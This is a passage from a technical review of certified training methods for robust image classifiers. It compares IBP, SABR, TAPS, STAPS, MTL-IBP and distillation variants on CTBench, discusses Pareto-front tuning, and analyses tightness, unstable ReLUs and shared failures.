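With three runs per method, two means must differ by roughly 2.3 standard deviations to be significantly different at the 95% level. At 2/255, the leads of all four newer methods over IBP are well above this threshold, as is SABR's 2.3-point lead over TAPS. SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP are within 0.4 points of each other, too close to tell apart.

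At 8/255, the mean certified accuracies of all five methods lie within 0.43 points, and none of the differences is meaningful. STAPS has the lowest certified accuracy in the main table but the highest mean over three seeds, so the ranking at this radius is largely due to chance. But SABR's advantage over IBP in natural accuracy is real, with means over three seeds of 52.51% and 48.74% and standard deviations below 0.4.

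On MNIST at 0.1, SABR and TAPS lead IBP by only about 0.2 points, though that is more than chance would explain. At 0.3, TAPS leads IBP by 0.08 points, which could easily be chance.

The figures in the main table exceed the three-seed means in 18 of the 25 cases, as would be expected if the search partly selected settings that happened to suit its fixed seed. The means are therefore the better guide when differences are small.

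### Why the gains are at the small radius

The IBP network at 2/255 is easy to verify. It withstands attack on 56.10% of the test images, and MN-BaB certifies 55.99%. Its main weakness is that it misclassifies nearly a third of the unperturbed images. SABR corrects many of these mistakes, raising natural accuracy by 10.4 points and certified accuracy by 7.6 points over IBP.

At 8/255, SABR's accuracy on unperturbed images is also 4.2 points higher than IBP's, but its certified accuracy is practically the same. A perfect verifier could add at most 0.8 points, because only 36.11% of the images withstand attack on the SABR network. Most of the additional images that SABR classifies correctly can still be misclassified under attack.

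The tuned settings stay much closer to IBP at 8/255 than at 2/255. At 8/255, SABR's box has 70% of the full radius, STAPS's box has 90%, and MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss half of the weight. At 2/255, the box ratio λ is 0.1 and the IBP weight α is 0.01. Mao and colleagues conclude that networks need stronger pressure towards tight bounds to remain certifiable at larger perturbations. The newer methods work by relaxing that pressure, so they have less room to improve on IBP at 8/255.

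TAPS does worse than SABR at 2/255, and the benchmark results don't fully separate the possible reasons. TAPS passes the whole ball through the early layers, where experiments with STAPS suggest that a small box helps. The two methods' tuned settings also differed. SABR used a training radius of 3/255 with κ = 0.3 and ReLU shrinking, while TAPS used 2/255 with κ = 0 and no shrinking. TAPS is the only method whose certified accuracy at 2/255 is below its published value. Mao and colleagues kept the published network split for TAPS, so a wider search might have found a better setting.

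### A higher figure from a different kind of network

The TAPS paper's 2023 comparison at 8/255 includes SortNet, by Bohang Zhang and others, which reached 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy. That is about five points more certified accuracy than any IBP-based method in CTBench, so the dataset does not seem to be what keeps those methods near 35%.

SortNet replaces ReLU layers with operations that limit how fast the scores can change. If no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value, a perturbation of 8/255 can change the gap between two scores by at most 16/255. The network is then robust to that perturbation at every input where the true class leads by more than 16/255. Because the architecture provides this guarantee, training does not have to tighten interval bounds through many layers.

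SortNet does worse than STAPS on the other four benchmarks. It certifies 56.94% at 2/255, about as much as CTBench's IBP network, and 18.18% on TinyImageNet. Müller and colleagues add that a SortNet network can be robust to only one type of perturbation at a time. Alternatives to IBP do not generally do better at 8/255. CTBench quotes results for a version of randomised smoothing that certified at most 14.57%. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input, and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

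*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius. The comparison with SortNet cannot settle this, because SortNet differs from the other methods in both architecture and training. One result in CTBench suggests ReLU networks could do better. A CNN7 trained with EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training, has an adversarial accuracy of 42.48% at 8/255. Its true robust accuracy may be lower, and Mao and colleagues could not certify the network on any of the first ten test images. But if most of that robustness is real, the limit comes from training ReLU networks to be certifiable with intervals, not from what these networks can represent.

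### TinyImageNet and the limits of the tuning

The largest gap between the newer methods in CTBench is on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 5.4 points higher than that of STAPS and 6.8 points higher than that of SABR. The gap is more than 20 standard deviations, so it is certainly not due to chance. It could still come from tuning, because repeated runs with the same settings don't test whether other settings would work better.

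De Palma trained CNN7 with SABR and MTL-IBP four times each and certified the networks with OVAL, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. On TinyImageNet, SABR reached 41.13% natural and 26.46% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 41.20% natural and 26.37% certified accuracy. SABR's certified accuracy was 5.5 percentage points higher than in CTBench and about the same as MTL-IBP's.

CTBench's search rule probably explains why it missed this. The search started from the published λ of 0.4 and allowed only increases. The resulting SABR network had an adversarial accuracy of 21.16% and a certified accuracy of 20.96%, so almost every image it classified correctly under attack was also certified. This suggests that training had pushed too hard for tight bounds and that a smaller box might have helped, but the search did not try one. For MTL-IBP, by contrast, Mao and colleagues searched over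 α directly. The chosen setting has the largest α, L1 weight and κ in the search, so better settings may lie outside the range.

STAPS used a λ of 0.6 on TinyImageNet, chosen under the same rule, so its 22.31% may also be well below what it can achieve. De Palma's experiments do not include TAPS or STAPS. CROWN-IBP, an older method with a sound loss, reached 22.14% in CTBench, and its difference from the STAPS result could be due to chance. In the published figures, STAPS led CROWN-IBP by more than four points.

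On CIFAR-10, De Palma's results and CTBench both suggest that SABR and MTL-IBP reach about the same certified accuracy. At 2/255, SABR certified 63.54% and MTL-IBP 63.21%, and at 8/255 they certified 35.16% and 35.06%. The two studies used different codebases and verifiers.

### Learning from a network that resists attacks

Several newer results come from distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. De Palma uses an adversarially trained teacher with the same CNN7 architecture as the student. The aim is for the student to learn the features behind the teacher's high natural accuracy while a certified training loss keeps the bounds tight.

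His main method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's value for unit $i$ of the last hidden layer on the unperturbed image, $h_i$ the student's value on the attacked image, and $[l_i, u_i]$ the student's IBP interval. The penalty first shrinks the interval towards the attacked value, and then measures how far its more distant end is from the teacher's value:

$$R = \sum_i \max\Big\{\big((1-\alpha)h_i + \alpha l_i - t_i\big)^2,\; \big((1-\alpha)h_i + \alpha u_i - t_i\big)^2\Big\}$$

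With α = 0, the penalty compares the student's features on the attacked input with the teacher's features. With α = 1, it is a sound upper bound on the squared distance between the two for any allowed perturbation. De Palma uses the same α as in the CC-IBP loss and multiplies the penalty by 5 divided by the number of units.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, apply the teacher to the class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, is MTL-IBP with a different attack loss:

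$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the unperturbed one. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the true class's lead grows, but the new term is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.8 and another 0.1, the ideal difference between the student's scores for those classes is ln 8, or about 2.1.

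The table lists natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The first five rows are De Palma's averages over four to six runs, and the last two come from Melis and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 79.38 / 63.54 | 52.34 / 35.16 | 41.13 / 26.46 |
| SABR with distillation | 81.22 / 64.33 | 53.14 / 35.11 | 43.92 / 27.31 |
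| CC-IBP | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 63.21 | 54.22 / 35.06 | 41.20 / 26.37 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| CC-Dist, rerun in CTBench's code | 81.04 / 59.80 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 43.79 / 23.57 |

The comparison between CC-Dist and CC-IBP is the most reliable, because De Palma ran both six times with the same code and verifier. Distillation raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points and natural accuracy by 1.8 points at 2/255, and by 1.2 and 2.6 points on TinyImageNet. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for any of these gains. At 8/255, only natural accuracy clearly improved. The gain in SABR's certified accuracy is similar in size but less certain, since its intervals overlap. Distillation also requires training a teacher first.

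Comparisons across papers are weaker evidence. CC-Dist's average at 2/255 is 0.4 points above the three-seed mean for MTL-IBP in CTBench, a gap that could come from differences in code, tuning or verification. The comparison between AD-CERT and CTBench is closer because Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on CTBench's code, but they certified with α,β-CROWN and compared one result per benchmark with CTBench's single runs. On MNIST, AD-CERT's lead over the best CTBench result is one image in 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and three at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it is 0.67 points. When they evaluated AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 again with the same settings for another comparison, certified accuracy was 0.12 points higher at 2/255 and 0.24 lower at 8/255.

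Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT certifies up to 5.4 points more than CC-Dist when both run in CTBench's code. The size of this lead depends on their rerun of CC-Dist, which certified 59.80% at 2/255, compared with 64.60% for the network they cite from De Palma's paper. The rerun used the teacher and settings chosen for AD-CERT. Its natural accuracy and resistance to attack were close to the original values, so the student was harder to verify but not noticeably easier to attack. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might close the gap. AD-CERT certifies half a point more than De Palma's original network, and its natural accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

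## Results across the whole trade-off between natural and certified accuracy

SABR's λ, MTL-IBP's α and IBP's κ all let researchers trade one accuracy for the other. Each method therefore offers a range of networks, and a benchmark with one setting per method depends on which network the researchers picked. Take two invented methods with three settings each, natural accuracy first:

| Tuned for | Method A | Method B |
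|---|---|---|
| natural accuracy | 82 / 61 | 80 / 60 |
| a balance | 79 / 63 | 78 / 64 |
| certified accuracy | 76 / 64 | 75 / 66 |

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. In the top row, A's setting dominates B's, but B's balanced setting dominates A's setting for certified accuracy. Two papers that each compared one of these pairs would therefore reach opposite conclusions about A and B, even though both reported correct figures.

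A method's Pareto front consists of the settings that none of its other settings dominates. In this example the two fronts cross, and the joint front contains 82/61 and 79/63 (natural/certified accuracy) from A, and 78/64 and 75/66 from B. A is better for anyone who needs a natural accuracy of 79% or more, and B is better for everyone else. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a general guide, recommends comparing fronts so that readers can rule out that a paper picked a flattering setting.

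Researchers in certified training have tuned their methods for different goals. Kaulen and colleagues note that CTBench maximised certified accuracy, that De Palma and colleagues maximised the sum of natural and certified accuracy when they introduced MTL-IBP, and that most other papers do not state their goal. Kaulen and colleagues therefore used the same search procedure to compute Pareto fronts for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP.

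### How the search works

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. Each run starts by training CNN7 with 10 random settings. Two Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and its uncertainty, then estimate the natural and certified accuracy of untried settings. The next trial uses the setting with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, the area that the front dominates in a plot of the two accuracies. If a front contains 79/63 and 76/64, a new setting with 78/64 adds a rectangle 2 points wide and 1 point high. A run ends after 100 trials, and Kaulen and colleagues merge the fronts of three runs with different random seeds.

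The search covers 12 to 14 settings at once, depending on the method. All methods share ten of them, including the learning rate, the optimiser, the length of the ε schedule, the L1 penalty and the training radius. IBP and CROWN-IBP add start and end values for κ. SABR and MTL-IBP add λ or α and the details of the attack. Kaulen and colleagues set minimum accuracies, for example 60% natural and 40% certified at 2/255, to avoid wasting trials on networks of little interest.

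Running a complete verifier on every trial would take far too long, so during the search Kaulen and colleagues measure certified accuracy as the share of images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN can certify. They then run α,β-CROWN only for settings on the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Where several settings perform almost identically, they verify just one. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) released 145 verified networks as *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, so others can check the results without repeating the search.

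### The fronts

The table gives both ends of each front and a setting from the middle, as natural and then certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Highest natural | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
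| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
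| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | – | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the joint front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is better at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. At 2/255, the evidence for SABR's advantage is stronger than the evidence for MTL-IBP's. SABR's middle setting beats the MTL-IBP setting with the highest natural accuracy on both measures, by 0.4 and 1.3 points. MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy exceeds SABR's by only 0.12 points, or 12 test images.

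The division is clearer on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 1.8 points above SABR's, while SABR reaches higher natural accuracies than any on MTL-IBP's front. But that front has only two settings, and they are almost the same. De Palma's repeated MTL-IBP runs averaged 1.4 points more natural accuracy than this front reaches, so the search missed some of the natural accuracy MTL-IBP can achieve. SABR's setting with 42.10% natural and 27.42% certified accuracy still beats his average by about a point on each measure. SABR's lead at high natural accuracy therefore seems real, but it is smaller than the gap between the fronts.

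The search raised SABR's published TinyImageNet result from 28.85% natural and 20.46% certified accuracy to 40.61% and 28.86%, but De Palma's SABR runs had already achieved most of this improvement. Compared with his average, the new setting's certified accuracy is 2.4 points higher and its natural accuracy is 0.5 points lower.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front. IBP and CROWN-IBP provide the points with the highest natural accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better where certified accuracy is higher. The differences are modest throughout. One IBP setting reached 52.59% natural and 35.09% certified accuracy, practically the same as the SABR result published by Müller and colleagues. IBP can therefore make up the four-point deficit in natural accuracy that it has in CTBench. When SABR is tuned equally widely, it leads again, but by only 2.3 points of natural accuracy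 at about the same certified accuracy.

The pattern is similar on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the joint front. One IBP setting reached 98.52% natural accuracy and 94.00% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark.

The fronts also help assess newer results reported at a single setting. Melis and colleagues presented AD-CERT's 40.06% natural and 28.19% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet as the best result so far, comparing it with CTBench's figures for SABR and MTL-IBP. On the fronts, SABR reaches 40.61% and 28.86% without a teacher network, which is better on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 65.08% is higher than any on the fronts, by less than half a percentage point.

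Kaulen and colleagues added CC-IBP and Exp-IBP in a smaller comparison that used only incomplete verifiers. At 2/255, CC-IBP did better than MTL-IBP at high natural accuracy and worse at high certified accuracy. Exp-IBP was slightly behind both. At 8/255, MTL-IBP dominated the other two by a small margin.

### Which settings mattered most

Kaulen and colleagues measured each setting's importance with fANOVA, which estimates how much of the variation in predicted accuracy comes from that setting. The result depends on the ranges searched, because a setting varied over a wider range can change the predicted accuracy more.

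For SABR and MTL-IBP, λ and α were very important on every benchmark. The training radius and the attack's radius also often mattered. The SABR setting that reached 81.96/64.11 uses a λ of 0.012, about an eighth of the published value, but trains at 1.5 times the test radius and multiplies the attack's radius by 2.85. It also spends 104 of its 160 epochs raising ε. SABR did better with longer schedules on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on TinyImageNet.

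On TinyImageNet, the best values of λ were 0.001 to 0.002, so the SABR loss was almost a plain attack loss. A network trained this way can still be certifiable when the radius is as small as 1/255. De Palma certified 17.4% of the first 500 TinyImageNet test images for a network trained only against attacks, and 32.6% for the student distilled from it. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figure for an attack-trained network was 1.2%.

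For IBP and CROWN-IBP, κ had the most consistent influence. Good settings gave the natural loss much more weight than earlier work had, often with longer schedules. Kaulen and colleagues list some end values for κ that are higher than the start values, which their search does not allow, so the listed end values are probably multipliers of the start values. If so, the final κ for IBP at 2/255 rises from 0.18 at the certified end of the front to 0.89 at the natural end. CTBench tried no κ above 0.3, which helps explain why its IBP networks have lower natural accuracy.

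CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depended strongly on the final β, the weight of the linear bounds. High values worked best at 2/255 and values near zero at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues had found the same when they introduced the method, but later work dropped the schedules for β and κ.

Varying one setting can still trace much of a front. Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP configuration for CIFAR-10 and varied only α, over 20 values from one millionth to 1. When certified with CROWN, the full search was about as good as this sweep at 8/255 and partly better at 2/255. A sweep needs far fewer training runs, but it starts from a carefully tuned configuration.

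The best network size may also vary along the front. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search at 2/255 with narrower, wider, shallower and deeper networks. The wide CNN7 did very well, in line with the theory of propagation tightness, but more than half of SABR's joint front came from the standard CNN7, mainly at high certified accuracy. They used a shorter time limit for verification in this search, which may have favoured smaller networks.

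### Undertuning or a different goal

Kaulen and colleagues found that their fronts dominate nearly all earlier results, and they see this as a sign that the earlier methods were undertuned. Mao and colleagues had made the same complaint about the work before CTBench. However, part of the gap to CTBench could arise because its search maximised certified accuracy, which does not favour the network with higher natural accuracy when two networks have equal certified accuracy.

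Comparing only the highest certified accuracies is a fairer test of CTBench. The table shows how the setting with the highest certified accuracy on each front differs from CTBench's network, in percentage points of natural and then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | +1.69 / 0.00 | +2.47 / +0.07 | +5.15 / +2.00 |
| CROWN-IBP | +8.73 / +3.83 | +1.48 / +2.19 | +2.38 / +0.06 |
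| SABR | +2.04 / +0.88 | +2.22 / −0.38 | +10.03 / +7.90 |
| MTL-IBP | +0.28 / +0.20 | −2.41 / +0.33 | +3.78 / +2.94 |

In six of the twelve cases, certified accuracy rose by more than half a point, so CTBench fell short of its goal. Three of these cases are on TinyImageNet, where SABR gained by far the most. In the other six, certified accuracy is within half a point of CTBench's, so they are not good evidence that CTBench was undertuned for certified accuracy. Four of these six gain around two points of natural accuracy, which CTBench did not tune for.

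Settings may not explain all of the gains. Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 without loss fusion because this generally worked better. They also used a different codebase and verifier from CTBench. To rule out an effect of the code, they retrained configurations from earlier papers at both CIFAR-10 radii and mostly got results close to the published ones. They did not do this with CTBench's configurations, so the check provides little evidence about the differences in the table.

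### How reliable the fronts are

In the main study, as in most work in this field, settings were chosen by their accuracy on the test images. To see how much this inflates the results, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing settings on a held-out fifth of the training images and evaluating them on the test set. Tuning on held-out images gave worse fronts than tuning on test images, at every point for 2/255 and almost everywhere for 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise.

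The direction of this effect is expected, but its size is harder to interpret. Holding out images leaves a fifth less training data, which alone could lower both accuracies, unless one retrains with the chosen settings on the full set. The inflation probably affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between methods, because every method had 300 trials in which to benefit from luck.

The fronts also depend partly on luck, because the search trains each setting only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the settings on the 2/255 fronts with three seeds, some settings dominated others on average, so the averages no longer formed fronts. Some settings had reached the fronts through a lucky run, and the search probably missed others because their single run was unlucky.

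For this reason, they treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds. This threshold is lenient. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, two equally good settings will differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, which is closer to what CTBench found for several methods, this happens about 8% of the time. SABR's gain of 8 points on TinyImageNet is very unlikely to be due to variation between seeds, but the order of SABR and MTL-IBP at the certified end of the 2/255 fronts could be.

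The fast verifiers used in the search may also have missed good settings. Kaulen and colleagues compared how CROWN and α,β-CROWN ranked the settings on each front. The average rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. It was between 0.84 and 1 at 8/255, but at 2/255 it was 0.67 for SABR and 0.33 for MTL-IBP, and on TinyImageNet it was 0.39 for SABR. A complete verifier adds most in these cases with low correlation. A setting whose networks only a complete verifier can certify scores poorly during the search and may never reach the final check, so the true fronts of SABR and MTL-IBP at small radii could be higher. However, each correlation comes from only 2 to 13 settings, which are too similar for a precise estimate.

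The search ranges also limit the results. Kaulen and colleagues intended to include all values from the literature, but they capped λ at 0.5, below the published value of 0.7 for SABR at 8/255. SABR's best certified setting at 8/255 uses the maximum λ of 0.5, and it is the only setting in the comparison with CTBench whose certified accuracy is lower than CTBench's. On TinyImageNet, the best values of λ and α are at or near the lower limit of 0.001. The search also did not tune κ for SABR or MTL-IBP, although CTBench chose a κ of 0.3 for SABR at 2/255.

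More trials might also have improved the results. SABR's hypervolume on TinyImageNet grew by 7% between the 50th and 75th trials of each run and by another 2% in the last 25. By contrast, MTL-IBP's front at 2/255 had stopped improving. All networks trained with batches of 512 images, four times the usual size on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, although preliminary experiments had shown that large batches lower accuracy.

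### TAPS and STAPS

Kaulen and colleagues did not test TAPS or STAPS, so it is unknown where these methods fall on the joint fronts. No later study seems to have determined this. Melis and colleagues include both methods in their 2026 comparison, but with only one setting per benchmark, copied from CTBench, and they vary the trade-off parameter only for AD-CERT. The closest approximation to a front for STAPS comes from the CTBench experiment that varied λ at 2/255 and kept the other settings fixed.

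The existing single results look weaker than the new fronts. At 2/255, the SABR setting with 79.90/64.49 natural/certified accuracy beats the CTBench results of both STAPS and TAPS on both measures. At 8/255, even the IBP setting with 50.98/35.35 narrowly beats TAPS. On TinyImageNet, SABR's best certified setting is 10 points above STAPS in natural accuracy and 6.5 points above it in certified accuracy.

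But these comparisons are between one lightly tuned network and the best of 300 trials, the kind of comparison the study warns against. On TinyImageNet, CTBench used a far larger λ for STAPS than the values that worked best for SABR, so a full search might improve STAPS as much as it improved SABR. TAPS has no λ, but it could benefit from a better training radius, a longer schedule or a different cut.

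The software for such a test now exists, since version 1.0.0 of RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN*, the library behind the study, includes TAPS, STAPS and the search procedure. The main obstacle is computing time. The search for SABR at 2/255 took 227 hours, not counting complete verification. In CTBench, a TAPS run at this radius took nearly five times as long as a SABR run, so a TAPS search of the same size might take about 1,000 hours.

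## Inside the trained networks, and the cost of verifying them

Two networks with similar accuracies can differ greatly internally, and these differences affect how long verification takes. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues examined their trained networks for loose bounds, unstable ReLUs, inactive units and shared failures. The results are correlations between networks trained by different methods with separately tuned settings, so a property that accompanies high certified accuracy may not cause it.

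### Propagation tightness

At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, lower propagation tightness always goes with higher certified accuracy across the six certified-training methods in CTBench. A tightness of 1 means that IBP loses nothing, and the best networks have a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, tightness is much higher overall and the relation is weaker. Networks with similar tightness can differ clearly in certified accuracy, and the one with the lowest tightness isn't always the best.

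Six methods would fall into a given order by chance only once in 720 times, so the relation at small radii is probably real. Some individual ranks are less certain. On MNIST at radius 0.1, all six certified accuracies are within 0.31 points of each other, and SABR and STAPS swap places when averaged over three seeds.

Mao and colleagues reported the values themselves for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 in their earlier study of interval bounds. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from the original papers.

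| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Natural / certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Natural / certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

At both radii, natural accuracy falls with every increase in tightness. The relationship between tightness and certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, COLT, IBP-R and SABR all have much lower tightness than IBP and certify more images. At 8/255, SABR and IBP have the highest tightness and certify three to five points more than COLT and IBP-R.

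At 8/255, SABR's tightness and certified accuracy are almost the same as IBP's. At 2/255, its tightness is less than a quarter of IBP's, and its certified accuracy is 6.4 points higher. In CTBench, SABR's lead over IBP is similarly large at 2/255 and negligible at 8/255.

PGD training gives by far the lowest tightness values, yet verifiers can certify almost nothing on PGD-trained networks of this kind, so low tightness alone does not make a network certifiable. The perfect ordering in CTBench may therefore result partly from selection, because tuning had already excluded settings whose networks were too hard to verify.

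Changing one setting within a method gives better evidence than comparing methods. When Mao and colleagues lowered SABR's λ for a CNN7 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, tightness dropped sharply, and both natural and certified accuracy rose until λ reached 0.4 and tightness fell below 0.5. Müller and colleagues had chosen a λ of 0.1 at this radius, so the turning point probably depends on the other settings. Still, the lower tightness may not have caused the gain, since a smaller λ also gives the attack more influence on training.

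Another experiment helps explain why SABR resembles IBP at 8/255. Across three values of λ and many values of ε, tightness depended mainly on the radius of SABR's small box, λε, and much less on ε itself. In CTBench, that radius is 0.3/255 for the network tested at 2/255 and 5.6/255 for the one tested at 8/255, an almost nineteenfold increase for a fourfold increase in test radius.

### Unstable ReLUs

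Branch and bound works by splitting unstable ReLUs, so their number is a more direct measure of how hard a network is to verify. Mao and colleagues estimated this number for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For a lower bound, they passed 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image through the network and counted the ReLUs that switched between active and inactive. For an upper bound, they counted the ReLUs whose IBP interval contains zero. The last column gives the time they needed to certify the test set.

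| Method | Unstable, sampled | Unstable, IBP bound | Certification, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% | 36 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% | 53 |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% | 44 |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% | 31 |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% | 83 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% | 75 |

These shares are small, but CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. The IBP network therefore has at least 2,200 unstable ReLUs for a typical image, and the MTL-IBP network has between 3,500 and 7,900.

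In networks trained with IBP, the share of unstable ReLUs found by sampling is very close to the IBP upper bound, as Mao and colleagues report for certifiably trained networks in general. In networks trained with SABR, STAPS or MTL-IBP, however, the upper bound is at least twice the sampled share, and the true share could lie anywhere between the two. Sampling may miss many unstable ReLUs because random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel out, whereas a perturbation aimed at one ReLU can move its input much further.

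The gap between the two estimates also contains stable ReLUs that IBP cannot prove stable. A verifier with tighter bounds can prove some of these stable without splitting. This is one reason a complete verifier gains so much on networks trained with SABR, STAPS or MTL-IBP.

Certification time tends to rise with the number of unstable ReLUs, but only loosely. STAPS and MTL-IBP took about twice as long as IBP, as expected. But SABR took about half as long as STAPS despite having a higher upper bound on unstable ReLUs, and TAPS was slightly faster than IBP. The number of splits also depends on how close the margins are to zero, which the share of unstable ReLUs doesn't capture.

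On MNIST, both adversarial and certified training produced far fewer unstable ReLUs than ordinary training, and certified training had the stronger effect at the radius used in training. With ε = 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the network from EDAC, the improved form of adversarial training. Fewer unstable ReLUs mean fewer linear pieces within the ball, so the loss is smoother and easier to attack. Mao and colleagues point out that this fits the use of a single attack step in methods such as MTL-IBP.

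### Active units

IBP training tends to make ReLUs inactive. Shi and colleagues treated this as a defect and used one of their penalties to counter it. If they were right, better methods should keep more ReLUs active. Mao and colleagues tested this by counting the ReLUs that are active on unperturbed images. After ordinary training, 42.99% are active on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active units than IBP but higher natural and certified accuracy. At 0.3, these two methods kept more units active than at 0.1, but IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified-training methods kept more units active at the larger radius, although adversarial training did. Mao and colleagues suggest that a good method adapts the number of active units to the task, and that certified training still fails to do so at large radii.

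A low share of active units does not establish that a network wastes capacity, because the network may use different units for different images. Counting the units that are inactive on every test image would be a better test.

### Images that no network gets right

The certified-training methods fail on many of the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks MN-BaB could certify for each test image. They compared these counts with those expected if networks with the same certified accuracies failed independently.

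| Dataset and ε | No network certified: observed | Expected | All six certified: observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

On MNIST at 0.3, each of the six networks fails on about 620 of the 10,000 images, and all six fail on the same 452. Few of these failures are verifier timeouts. For the IBP network, an attack succeeds on 570 of the 620, so the network either misclassifies those images or is vulnerable to attack on them.

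The overlap also appears between architectures. With IBP training on MNIST at 0.3, CNN7 fails on 620 images and the smaller CNN5 on 771. They share 526 failures, compared with the 48 expected if the failures were independent. Mao and colleagues conclude that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, and propose curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples.

However, independence is a weak baseline. Ordinary classifiers also tend to make mistakes on the same blurred or ambiguous images, and at 8/255 these networks misclassify about half of the unperturbed images. The six networks share an architecture, a training set and the use of interval bounds in the loss. The counts do not show how much of the overlap comes from the images and how much from what the methods have in common.

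The overlap is far from complete at 2/255, where 7,650 images are certified for at least one network but only 6,441 for the best single network. Simply combining the networks would not reach the higher figure, because a user does not know in advance which network is right for a given image. But the difference suggests that many failures at this radius depend on the method or on chance in training, and not only on the images.

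Resistance to small perturbations carries over only partly to other kinds of image corruption. In CTBench, certified training improved accuracy on images with blur, noise or pixelation, but the methods with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on these images.

### How much depends on the verifier

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified each network with three verifiers. The last column gives the share of images that withstood attack.

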